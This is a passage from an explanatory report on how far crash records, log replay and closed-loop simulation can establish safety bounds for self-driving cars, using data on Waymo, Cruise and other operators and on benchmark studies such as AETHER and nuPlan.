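| 3 | 2.9 |

There were probably between one and three fatal crashes over these miles. Teoh and colleagues found none in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, lists one death, in a San Francisco collision in January 2025. Waymo's figures imply three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so it is very unlikely that more than three were fatal. Those figures could omit a fatal crash only if it fell outside Waymo's counting rules or the company had not yet obtained the police report.

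The data do not include a fatal crash in Dallas in August 2026, because they stop at the end of June and Dallas is not among the five metropolitan areas in the comparison. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane.

As that case shows, a car can be involved in a crash it did not cause. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and notes that fault is a legal question. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be the likely or possible main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Excluding fatal crashes that somebody else caused would give the limit of 1.1, but the human benchmark would then have to exclude drivers who were not to blame for their fatal crashes, which would lower it too.

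In the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles driven on surface streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's upper limit is below this rate, at 1.8, if it has had one fatal crash, but slightly above it if it has had two. The conclusion that Waymo cars are in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers therefore depends on a single crash.

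The benchmark of 2.2 is also probably too high. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drives more on slow streets, where collisions are less likely to kill, human drivers on the same streets would have a lower fatal crash rate.

The record therefore puts upper bounds on the rates of injury crashes, airbag deployments and serious crashes that are well below Waymo's human benchmark. For fatal crashes, the upper bound is near the human rate, so the record doesn't show that they are rarer. With one death, RAND's bound requires 435 million miles. The bound that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want is much further off, because the fleet has driven only about 11 million of the 3 billion hours required, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour.

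### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chose its own benchmark for human drivers, and the choice greatly affects the comparison. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 3.77 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.49. For San Francisco, the rates are 6.71 and 1.27, respectively. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of this gap, and the weighting toward dense streets probably explains most of the rest.

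The two analyses nevertheless find almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, because they also count Waymo's crashes differently. Waymo includes every crash with a reported injury, which gives 0.67 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues exclude some, such as crashes where someone complained of pain and then drove away, and get 0.28. Comparing Waymo's higher count for its own cars with the institute's lower rate for humans still gives a reduction of about 55%, although this pairing is unfair to Waymo and mixes different years.

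The studies are not fully independent. The institute's 50 million miles are part of Waymo's 271 million, and both mileage totals come from the company. Two of the institute's three researchers also worked with Waymo staff to write a checklist of good practice for such studies. But Waymo publishes its mileage, its crash list and the data behind its location weights, so outsiders can redo the calculation with different choices. In Waymo's June release, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute says that the fleet now drives enough for direct comparisons and that agreement between cities strengthens the conclusions.

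The correction for under-reporting has a modest effect: without it, Waymo's benchmark falls to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo concedes that a national estimate of under-reporting may not fit the cities where it operates. Airbag deployments provide a check, since Waymo does not correct that benchmark and still finds an 82% reduction.

Streetsblog USA objects to comparing a machine with the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, which sets the bar far too low. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on existing traffic, and that there is no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. The nearest substitute is a study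 that the reinsurer Swiss Re led with Waymo's participation. It found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent car models and 92% fewer than all human drivers.

Waymo's roads may also be easier than those human drivers use. According to Quartz (2026), analysts point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Removing freeways from the human data, as both studies do, partly corrects for this, as does weighting by location. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Neither study can adjust for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages, and none of the cities gets much snow. These gaps do not clearly favour Waymo. In the institute's study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers'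 crashes, which may mean that its cars drive more at night, when crash rates are higher. The record does not support a bound for snow or freeways.

It also does not support one for other cities. Waymo carries passengers in Dallas, Houston and Nashville, among other places, but says that it reports only on cities with enough miles for a statistical comparison. The rule is defensible, but it means that data for a new city are published only after the service has been running there for some time.

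Robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers their injury figures because there are no occupants to hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state regulator data showing that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Teoh and colleagues found that 81% of reportable crashes with an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with someone on board. Empty driving cannot explain the whole advantage, though, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the institute's figure of 68% covers crashes of every severity.

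Waymo cars can also request help from remote staff in confusing situations. The company says that the staff supply information and the car still does the driving. Whether this counts as full autonomy hardly matters for a performance bound, because the crash record already includes the effects of this help. The bound applies to the crash rate of the cars and their remote staff together. If the company later assigned many more cars to each worker, the old record would no longer describe the service.

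Crash rates do not count dangerous behaviour that does not end in a collision. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that Waymo recalled its cars in November after they had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. The company had no final remedy and kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. An earlier recall concerned school buses, and according to Humanoid Liability, regulators asked Waymo why a software update had not fixed the problem. If a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, those miles are recorded as crash-free. The comparison also omits crashes in which a Waymo stops without warning and two cars behind it hit each other but not the Waymo.

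Finally, Waymo pools the miles of every software version it has run without a human driver. It argues that separating the versions would leave too few crashes for a clear result, and that recent versions account for most of the miles because the fleet has grown so fast. Its published totals allow a rough check on recent versions. Subtracting the totals released in June from those released in September leaves about 50 million miles, driven between April and June 2026, with 134 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts. If Waymo did not revise its earlier figures, the reduction for that quarter alone was a little over 80%. Software that had recently become much worse would not produce this figure, but it is still an average over all the versions used that quarter.

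### What other operators disclose

No similar calculation is possible for other fleets. Companies must report crashes to the federal regulator but not miles driven, and according to IIHS, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so other companies' crash rates cannot be known.

The institute's data on Cruise, which General Motors owned, show why a crash count is not enough. Cruise cars had 41 reportable crashes while driving without a human on board, nearly all of them in 2023. Their crash rate would have equalled that of human drivers if they had driven 10 million miles, and Waymo's if they had driven 32 million. The crash reports do not show which distance is closer to the actual one.

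Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 53 crashes in the same files. Teoh and colleagues judged ten of them reportable, none of which happened in driverless operation. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Tesla is also testing driverless vehicles, but Tesla's crash rate cannot be calculated either without a driverless mileage figure. These companies may well be as safe as Waymo, but Waymo's record is not evidence that they are, because their cars run different software with different sensors.

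Disclosure also depends on companies telling regulators the truth. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The regulator later settled with Cruise over its incomplete report of the crash. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage monthly, broken down by place and by whether a human was driving. They add that reading crash accounts one by one, as they did, cannot continue as fleets grow.

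### Who carries the risk while the evidence accumulates

A fleet can establish this kind of bound only by driving on public roads, which exposes passengers, pedestrians and other drivers to risk while the miles accumulate. In 2020, the year Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix, its cars drove about 74,000 miles there without a human driver. Even with no injury crashes, that distance would have supported an upper limit of about 40 injury crashes per million miles, more than ten times the present human benchmark. To show a fatal crash rate below 2.2 per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

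Waymo describes its crash figures as a check made after release. It says it uses a separate review, which includes tests and a formal safety argument, to decide whether software is safe enough to release. The crash record can later show that these decisions turned out well, but it could not have justified the first one.

A large fleet gives faster warning than a small one. Waymo's cars now drive about 4 million miles a week and have roughly 11 injury crashes every four weeks. If an update doubled that rate, the company would see about 22, which would rarely happen by chance. It would probably notice within a month, after some 11 additional injury crashes. A doubling of the rate of serious crashes could go unnoticed for years, because the fleet has had only three so far.

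People outside the company see crash figures months later. Waymo published its second-quarter figures almost three months after the quarter ended, and the institute's study appeared 19 months after the last crash it covers. An operator can limit the number of passengers at risk by starting small. Waymo planned to carry only its own employees at first in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, but pedestrians and other drivers in those cities share the road with the cars from the start.

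## Why developers replay recorded drives, and what replay gets wrong

A crash record like Waymo's builds up only after release. Before then, developers often test new software on recordings of earlier drives, because supervised road tests are slow, expensive and risky for other road users.

### What road testing costs before release

The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build* reports that Morgan Stanley estimates the new Ojai costs about $125,000 and the older Jaguar about $200,000. The Ojai's base vehicle reportedly costs $38,000, and its driving hardware should cost less than $20,000. Together these are less than half of the $125,000 estimate, so either the estimate includes a lot besides parts or it is too high.

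Jain and colleagues argued in 2021 that expensive sensors limit how much a developer can test. That limit is probably looser now because hardware is getting cheaper. According to New Mobility News' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026), Waymo's latest sensor and computer set has 13 cameras instead of 29 and costs less than half as much as the previous one.

Safety drivers may cost more than the test cars. To drive RAND's 275 million failure-free miles in one year, a developer would need about 1,260 cars running around the clock at 25 miles per hour. At $125,000 each, the cars would cost about $157 million. The same miles take 11 million hours, so at an assumed $30 an hour, safety drivers' wages would come to $330 million. The developer would have to pay those wages again to test the next software version, even though it could reuse the cars.

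A developer has to fund its own testing before release, but passengers pay for some of the miles afterward. Hubbard reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, and each ride adds to the data on how often its cars crash. Fares may not yet cover the cost. The financial news site Parameter reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $7.51 billion in 2025, although that figure also covers other businesses.

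Road testing also delays development. Jain and colleagues say it takes days or weeks to see the result of a planner change on the road. Even then, the result is hard to compare with the previous one, because no two drives present the same situations. If the old version met a cyclist swerving around a parked van and the new version did not, a clean drive by the new version doesn't show that it is better.

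University researchers can rarely run road tests. Yang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) that most academic groups have difficulty getting vehicles, safety drivers and permits. Published road tests are hard to compare because they use different vehicles, sensors and situations.

### How log replay works

In log replay, an engineer can put any number of software versions through the same recorded situation:

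1. A car drives on public roads and records its sensor data. Perception software turns the data into a log of the position, heading, size and speed of every nearby road user, for example ten times a second.
2. The engineer picks an excerpt, often about ten seconds long, and puts a simulated car with the new software where the recording car was.
3. The new software receives the scene and chooses steering and speed, and the simulator moves the car accordingly.
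4. The simulator moves all other road users to their next recorded positions, whatever the tested car has done.
5. The simulator repeats steps 3 and 4 until the excerpt ends or the tested car hits something.

Replay is still a standard way to test planners. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes the two modes of nuPlan, a widely used public benchmark. In the non-reactive mode, other road users move exactly as recorded. In the reactive mode, a simple car-following formula controls the neighbouring vehicles, which sometimes makes them behave unnaturally.

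Replay goes wrong at step 4. Suppose that in the recording the car brakes from 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and stops at a red light, and the car behind stops two metres behind it. The new software brakes just as hard but starts one second earlier, so the car stops 10 metres sooner. The recorded car behind still drives to its original stopping place, which is now eight metres past the tested car's rear bumper, so the replay registers a rear-end collision. A real driver would have braked a second earlier too. Bergamini and colleagues warn that even slight braking can produce such a false crash.

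### SimNet's attempt to make recorded traffic react

Bergamini and colleagues tried to solve this problem by training a neural network, SimNet, on 1,000 hours of logs from 20 self-driving cars. SimNet takes a bird's-eye image of the map and surrounding traffic and predicts one road user's steering and speed for the next moment. The simulator runs SimNet separately for each road user, moves them all, moves the tested car as the car's own software directs, and repeats. Each simulated road user can therefore respond to where the tested car is now.

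To measure realism, they made the tested car follow its recorded path and compared the simulated road users' positions with the recorded ones. The average error was 0.76 metres after one second and 2.99 metres, most of a lane's width, after five. Plain replay has no error on this test because it copies the recorded positions.

In a test of reactivity, a stationary car was placed in front of a moving one. SimNet avoided a collision in 97% of scenes, while plain replay never did. But a 3% failure rate is still high, because real drivers should almost never hit a stationary car in this situation.

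Going from 10 to 100 hours of logs cut the five-second error by 25%, but going from 100 to 1,000 hours cut it by only another 6% and left reactivity unchanged.

Bergamini and colleagues then tested a planner that had learned to imitate human drivers. It had 60 rear collisions under replay and two with SimNet. Cases in which the planner was too passive rose from 32 under replay to 124 with SimNet.

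Some of the 60 rear collisions were false, because the tested car was driving only slightly slower than in the recording. Others came from a real fault, in which the planner failed to set off at a green light and the recorded car behind drove into the tested car. In SimNet the car behind waits, so the same fault counts as passiveness.

This reclassification can explain at most 60 of the 92 additional passive cases. In individual scenes, the researchers found that the planner would not start at a junction if the cars around it were standing still. It had apparently learned to treat the movement of other cars as the signal to go, an error known as causal confusion. Replay could not reveal this because the recorded cars always set off on time.

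SimNet also learned by imitation, and the researchers confirmed that it has the same fault. Simulated cars at a junction may therefore all wait for one another, which real drivers seldom do for long. The planner does have this fault, but the 124 cases are weak evidence of how often it would get stuck on the road.

### How many replayed crashes are false

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, compared replay with reactive traffic for four published end-to-end planners. They rebuilt 55 recorded street scenes as three-dimensional models so they could generate camera images and lidar readings wherever the tested car went. Each planner drove each scene three times for up to 12 seconds, once from the recorded starting state and twice from a slightly different one.

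They ran every episode twice, once with replayed traffic and once with reactive traffic. A reactive car follows its recorded path and speed until something blocks its way, then brakes. Four episodes failed for technical reasons, which left 656 pairs of runs.

Under replay, between 39% and 47% of episodes ended in a collision, depending on the planner. Li and colleagues counted a collision as the planner's fault unless its car was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. The table shows how many episodes had each kind of collision, and some had both.

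| Planner | At fault, replay | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, replay | Not at fault, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Reactive traffic eliminated almost all the collisions that were not the planner's fault. Under replay, 98% of these were rear-end collisions, and the tested car had braked harder than 4 m/s² shortly before in only 6% of them. Most of the false crashes therefore came from ordinary differences in speed, as in the red-light example.

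Li and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that replay undercounts the collisions that planners cause. At-fault collisions rose by 4 percentage points with reactive traffic, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 10, so the increase may be due to chance.

The planners ranked in the same order by overall score in both modes, although adjacent planners were too close to separate. A developer who only wanted to know which of these planners was best would have got the same answer from replay.

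The reactive results are not necessarily right either. Li and colleagues did not compare their reactive traffic with real driving, and its cars never change lanes. When they replaced it with three cars that follow a standard formula, the collision outcome changed in 52% of episodes for UniAD and 45% for TransFuser. Repeating a run with the same traffic changed the outcome in only 5% to 6% of episodes. The replacement also changed the amount of traffic, so these figures overstate the effect of behaviour alone, but they show how much a collision count can depend on the simulated traffic.

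The generated images add further uncertainty. In over a third of the at-fault collisions with reactive traffic, the tested car had strayed so far from the recorded path or heading that Li and colleagues did not trust the images.

Replay can also produce fewer collisions than a simulation in which other vehicles react. *REINS* (2026) tests a new planner on recorded highway traffic. The planner's collision rate rose from 6.12% under replay to 6.94% when nearby vehicles could react, and a competing planner's rose from 12.78% to 15.36%. A developer therefore can't treat the collision rate under replay as an upper limit.

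Rankings can change too, even between two kinds of reactive traffic. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), the planner PDM-Closed beat another planner, Diffusion-Planner, 75.2 to 68.8 on hard scenes when a simple formula controlled the other cars, but lost 67.3 to 75.7 when a learned model controlled them. The human driver's recorded path scored 68.8 with the formula and 85.9 with the learned model, which suggests that the formula was penalising normal driving.

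### Whether learned traffic reacts well enough

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests the simulated traffic itself. In each of its 2,636 scenarios, built from nuPlan recordings, the self-driving car departs from its recorded behaviour and other drivers have to respond. The car mainly changes its speed in 937 scenarios, its position across the road in 900, and its direction in 799, for example by taking a different turn. A planner generated the candidate manoeuvres, and the researchers removed those that were physically impossible or that other drivers could not reasonably be expected to handle.

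Plain replay produced a collision with the self-driving car in 83% of these scenarios. The scenarios were chosen to make replay fail, so the 83% is not an estimate of how often replay fails in general, but they are a demanding test for the learned traffic models.

Zhang and colleagues counted the vehicles that hit the self-driving car through their own fault. The average per scenario was 0.98 for replay, 0.62 for the worst of six learned models and 0.14 for the best. Even the best model therefore produced about one such collision in every seven scenarios, which a reasonable driver should have been able to avoid.

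The best model, TrajTok, did far better when it controlled the self-driving car as well as the traffic, with 0.01 collisions per scenario, because it can then coordinate both sides of each encounter. In a real test, the car follows its own software, and the traffic model has to respond to moves it did not generate.

Benchmarks usually judge traffic models by how closely they reproduce recordings, but this is an unreliable guide to how well the models react. The MTR model had an average position error of 2.55 metres against the recordings, compared with 1.94 for CTG, but it had less than a quarter as many collisions when the self-driving car departed from the log. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to imitation learning, because the recordings a model learns from contain few examples of how people respond to the unusual manoeuvres that a new planner might make.

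### Whether replay scores predict simulated driving

The simplest use of a recording is an open-loop test, in which the software's outputs are scored but do not affect the data it receives next. Many early tests of this kind measured how far the planned path was from the human driver's. This is a poor measure of driving skill, because a small neural network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, and nothing about the road or other traffic, matched the best scores on one popular dataset.

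In NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, the software produces one four-second plan. The benchmark evaluates that plan against the recorded traffic for collisions, near misses, road departures, comfort and progress. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test, meaning the software's actions change what it faces next. The software drives 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other traffic can respond.

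In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues at Bosch (2026) examined whether a good NAVSIM score predicts a good Bench2Drive score. They collected published results for 15 systems rather than running new tests, and found both scores for eight.

The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical order. The older measure, distance from the human path, had no significant correlation with performance in simulated driving in a separate set of seven systems.

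The parts of the NAVSIM score differed widely in how well they predicted the Bench2Drive result:

| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.90 |
| Progress along the route | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.45 |

The collision measure, which matters most for a safety bound, was the weakest predictor. One reason is that all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, so there was little variation to predict from. Another is that Bench2Drive also penalises slow driving. SafeDrive had the best collision score in NAVSIM but came only fifth in Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution.

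They also argue that fixed traffic hides the effects of aggressive driving. If a planner cuts in just ahead of another car, the recorded car carries on as before, whereas a real driver might brake suddenly or swerve. *WorkIng* (2026), which tests planners at highway roadworks, reports a related limitation in its open-loop replay, which cannot show how a planner trades progress against safety because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

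With only eight systems, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only the correlations for the overall score and progress do. Even the correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The systems also differ in their sensors, network designs and training data, and Bench2Drive scores can vary by about five points between runs of the same system.

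Small differences in NAVSIM scores also mean little now. Most of the scores Yang and colleagues collected for recent systems are between 89 and 92, and the researchers warn that differences this small are hard to distinguish from random variation.

Even with a larger sample, the correlation would not be evidence about real crashes, because both benchmarks are artificial. A high correlation means that a test requiring less computation predicts the result of a simulation requiring more. Whether that simulation predicts what happens on the road depends on the reality gap.

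### What developers can establish with replay

Replay works best for perception, which engineers can check offline. If new perception software detects all of 3,000 independently sampled pedestrians in the original data, the same calculation as for the hospital shuttle shows, with 95% confidence, that the software misses fewer than one in 1,000 under the recorded conditions. A pedestrian who appears in a hundred consecutive images counts as only one sample.

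This statistical guarantee covers detection, not crashes. It also applies only to the sensors that made the recording. Footage from Waymo's 29-camera cars doesn't directly show what its 13-camera cars would have seen. Developers can generate the missing views, but this introduces errors. In the AETHER study, UniAD's detection score was 0.380 on real images and 0.265 on generated ones, even when the generated images followed the recorded path.

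Replay also helps engineers find regressions, which are faults in a new version that the old one did not have. The engineer runs both versions on the same excerpts and examines the cases where they differ. A false rear-end collision then takes some time to check but does little harm, as long as somebody does check it. Comparing versions of one system may also be more reliable than comparing rival systems. Wang and colleagues cite research by Waymo in which open-loop errors and closed-loop failures followed a regular relationship within one family of models, but not across families.

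None of this gives a bound on the crash rate. Replay is accurate as long as the new software drives exactly as the recorded car did, but then it only repeats a known outcome. Once the software drives differently, the recording doesn't show how other people would respond to it. Replay is therefore least reliable where the new software behaves differently from the old, which is mainly where new software matters for safety.

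Collision counts from these tests also can't be used as collision rates for ordinary driving. In the AETHER study, 139 of the 656 reactive episodes included an at-fault collision, and all 656 together amount to at most 2.2 hours of driving. That rate, far too high for any taxi service to operate at, reflects research planners in short, selected scenes, some with deliberately altered starting states.

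A larger archive would solve only part of the problem. SimNet's 1,000 hours are about 25,000 miles at RAND's assumed speed, while matching the human rate of reported crashes requires 1.6 million failure-free miles. A large taxi fleet has recorded far more than that, but its recordings show how people responded to the software driving at the time, not how they would respond to the new software.

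## How closely simulated driving matches real driving

Recordings lack other people's responses to the new software. A closed-loop simulator is meant to supply them by calculating what would happen after each action of the tested car. It can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone, and cheaply enough to cover enormous distances. In February, Waymo (2026) reported that its software had driven billions of virtual miles, compared with nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads. Those virtual miles can support a performance bound only if we know how often a simulated result would match the real one.

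### What a closed-loop simulator has to model

Like log replay, a closed-loop simulator moves the tested car and the other road users in small time steps. It must also calculate how the other road users respond and, in a full test, what the car's sensors would measure. An error at any step affects every later step.

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six components, each of which can be simulated or real:

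- the scenario, meaning the road, the weather and the light
- the other road users and how they behave
- perception, meaning what the cameras, radar and lidar report
- localization, the car's estimate of its own position
- actuation, which covers steering, brakes, throttle and the car's physical motion
- the computer and software that control the car, including their delays

Differences in computing delay between the simulator and the real car are easy to overlook, but they can change the result of a test. In the earlier car-following example, a car at 20 metres per second needed a gap of just under 19 metres if it held its speed for half a second before braking. If the real car's computer takes a tenth of a second longer than the simulated one, the car travels two metres further before braking and needs a gap of more than 20 metres. With a gap of 19 metres, the car would then pass the test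 in the simulator but hit the car ahead in real driving.

Developers can replace simulated components with real ones, at increasing cost:

| Type of test | The car | What its sensors report |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated surroundings |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Simulated, but with a real part such as the control computer | Usually simulated surroundings |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real, usually on an empty track | Mostly simulated surroundings |
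| Mixed reality | Real, on a track | Real surroundings with virtual objects added |
| Track or road test | Real | Real surroundings |

These labels are loose, and two tests with the same label may simulate different things.

### Scenes rebuilt from recordings and learned world models

Traditional simulators such as CARLA render their scenes from hand-built models, as video games do. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) made this approach more realistic by building copies of 15 road junctions in Beijing and filling them with 800 traffic scenarios taken from 100 hours of roadside camera footage. The other road users still follow their recorded paths, because Yu and colleagues consider existing models of reactive traffic unstable at crowded junctions. The simulator therefore shares the main fault of log replay, which is that other road users don't react to the car being tested.

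A newer method turns a recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene, from which a computer can generate camera images at new positions. AlpaSim, a simulator used in a 2026 research challenge, works this way. According to *Argus* (2026), its scenes are faithful only near the path of the recording car, so AlpaSim keeps the tested car within four metres of that path. The car can change lanes but not take a different turn. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts the open-source driving software openpilot to these scenes. Its other road users replay the log too, so traffic can behave unrealistically even when the scene looks real.

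Rebuilt scenes seem to improve on hand-built ones. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reports running the same driving system three times each in reality, in a plain simulator and in a scene rebuilt from recordings. The system's path in the rebuilt scene was closer to its real path than its path in the plain simulator was, and its steering in the rebuilt scene was stable. The researchers call these results preliminary.

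A learned world model is a neural network that generates the sensor data itself, in response to what the car does. Waymo built its World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied set of videos. The World Model produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the other road users or change the weather by describing it in words. Waymo says that its generated scenes remain realistic when the car strays too far from the recorded route for scenes rebuilt from recordings, which break down visually.

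Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. Such scenes can reveal faults that years of road testing would miss, but they are the hardest to check because almost no real encounters exist to compare them with. Waymo's announcement gives no figures on how often simulated and real outcomes agree.

The British company Wayve has developed similar models. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes one that generates matching video for several cameras and lets engineers specify the car's motion, the other road users, the weather and the road layout. Wayve says that simulated tests with its successor, GAIA-3, closely mirror real driving results and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests has fallen fivefold, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. These claims can't support a performance bound without the number of tests, the outcomes compared or the original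 rejection rate. In a project funded by the British government, Wayve and the University of Warwick are studying whether such models can be used for formal safety evaluation, according to the trade site EVMagz.

### False confidence and false alarms

A simulator causes *false confidence* when the car passes a simulated test but would fail the corresponding real one, and a *false alarm* when the car fails the simulated test but would pass the real one. Only false confidence can make a safety bound false.

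Suppose a developer simulates 10,000 situations and the car crashes in 10. If six of those crashes are false alarms, the car would crash in only four of the situations on the road. The bound "no more than 10 crashes in these 10,000 situations" is then looser than necessary but still true. Now suppose the car would also crash on the road in 20 of the situations it passed in simulation. The total is then 24 crashes, so the bound is false.

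False alarms still do harm, because engineers may make the car needlessly timid to get rid of them.

False alarms can also hide missed crashes when only overall crash rates are compared. A simulator that produces 20 false alarms and misses 20 real crashes gets the overall rate exactly right despite being wrong in 40 situations. The next software version may have fewer false alarms and more missed crashes, which would make the simulated rate too low. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to run matched tests in simulation and reality and publish how many fall into each combination of pass and fail.

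### Why realistic images are not enough

Published research contains little evidence of this kind. In their October 2026 mapping of the field, Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications. Of the selected studies, 179 (76%) tried to reduce the reality gap, and the other 56 only measured it. Fifteen of the 179 did not substantively evaluate whether they had succeeded.

They sorted the main measurements into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies reported measurements from more than one family, and only three covered all four. Sensor data and perception was the most common family, with 107 studies, while 34 studies reported safety outcomes. Only two studies tried to reproduce the timing of the car's computing hardware.

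The focus on sensor data matters because a simulated test with realistic images can still give the wrong verdict. The simulation in the braking example above would do so even if every image were perfect. An error in an image affects the verdict only if it changes the car's driving enough to turn a pass into a failure or the reverse. Researchers have to test both whether image errors change the driving and whether those changes alter the verdict. Making the sky look more natural may not affect the driving, while two images that look alike to a person can produce different responses inside a neural network.

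Improving one component also leaves the others as they were. A photorealistic car that never brakes for anyone will still cause false rear-end collisions.

The mapping covers only peer-reviewed papers in one database and excludes industrial reports, so it doesn't show what companies measure privately. Lambertenghi and colleagues also couldn't determine how many of the 61 studies traced an error from sensor data to verdict, and that number may be much smaller than 61.

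### Experiments with small physical cars

To compare verdicts directly, researchers must run the same tests in simulation and reality, including tests that the car fails. They often use small cars because crashing them is cheap and harmless.

An early study, *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), compared a one-sixteenth-scale car with a simulated copy, using three neural networks that steer from camera images. All three could complete 50 laps in normal conditions. The researchers then degraded the images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and low contrast, at five strengths each.

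The comparison covered 285 pairs of simulated and real laps. The result was equally severe in 58% of the pairs, worse in reality in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. Of 36 pairs with small image changes designed to fool the network, however, 16 were worse in simulation and none was worse in reality.

The figures on false confidence are more useful for a bound. Of 86 settings that the cars passed in simulation, the real car left its lane or the track in 25, or 29%. Stocco and colleagues looked for a way to predict these failures. Because they had run every setting on the real car, they could work out what fewer real tests would have found. Repeating only the settings in which the network had been relatively uncertain during simulation would have cut real tests by about half and still caught 21 of the 25 failures. This is a good way to find faults with a limited budget, but the real car failed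 in four of the 44 settings that this rule would have skipped, which is far too many to treat such settings as safe.

Some of the disagreement between the simulated and real cars may come from differences between their networks rather than from the simulator, which is an important weakness of the study. The networks had the same design, but the researchers trained one set on simulated images and the other on real ones.

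*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four types of test using the same software in each: software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed reality and fully real driving. A small car had to stay in its lane and avoid stationary obstacles on indoor tracks. It ran either an end-to-end network that used a camera or a modular system that detected obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor.

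The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or lane departure. In the harder layout, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it. The second room had an unfamiliar background and a different track.

| System and layout | Real | Software only | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy layout | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
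| End-to-end, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy layout | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

The software-only simulator gave both false alarms and false confidence for the same driving system, the end-to-end network. The false alarms came in the hard layout and the false confidence in the second room. A developer therefore could not correct the simulator's results by assuming it was always too strict or always too lenient.

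The simulator modelled the car's motion poorly. Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one, and its left turns had a 45% smaller radius. In the hard layout, however, the network failed just as often when a real car did the driving and only the images were simulated, so the motion model does not explain the false alarms there. The images are the more likely cause, because the network had learned from real camera footage and the simulated images of obstacles scored only 0.21 for similarity to real ones, where 1 means identical. Mixed-reality images scored 0.93, as expected, since most of each image was real.

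To test the cause of the modular system's failures, the researchers bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs in the hard layout, where it had failed half the time with its own sensor. The planner was sound, but the real sensor sometimes detected obstacles too late. Simulation didn't reveal this problem because the simulated sensor performed better than the real one.

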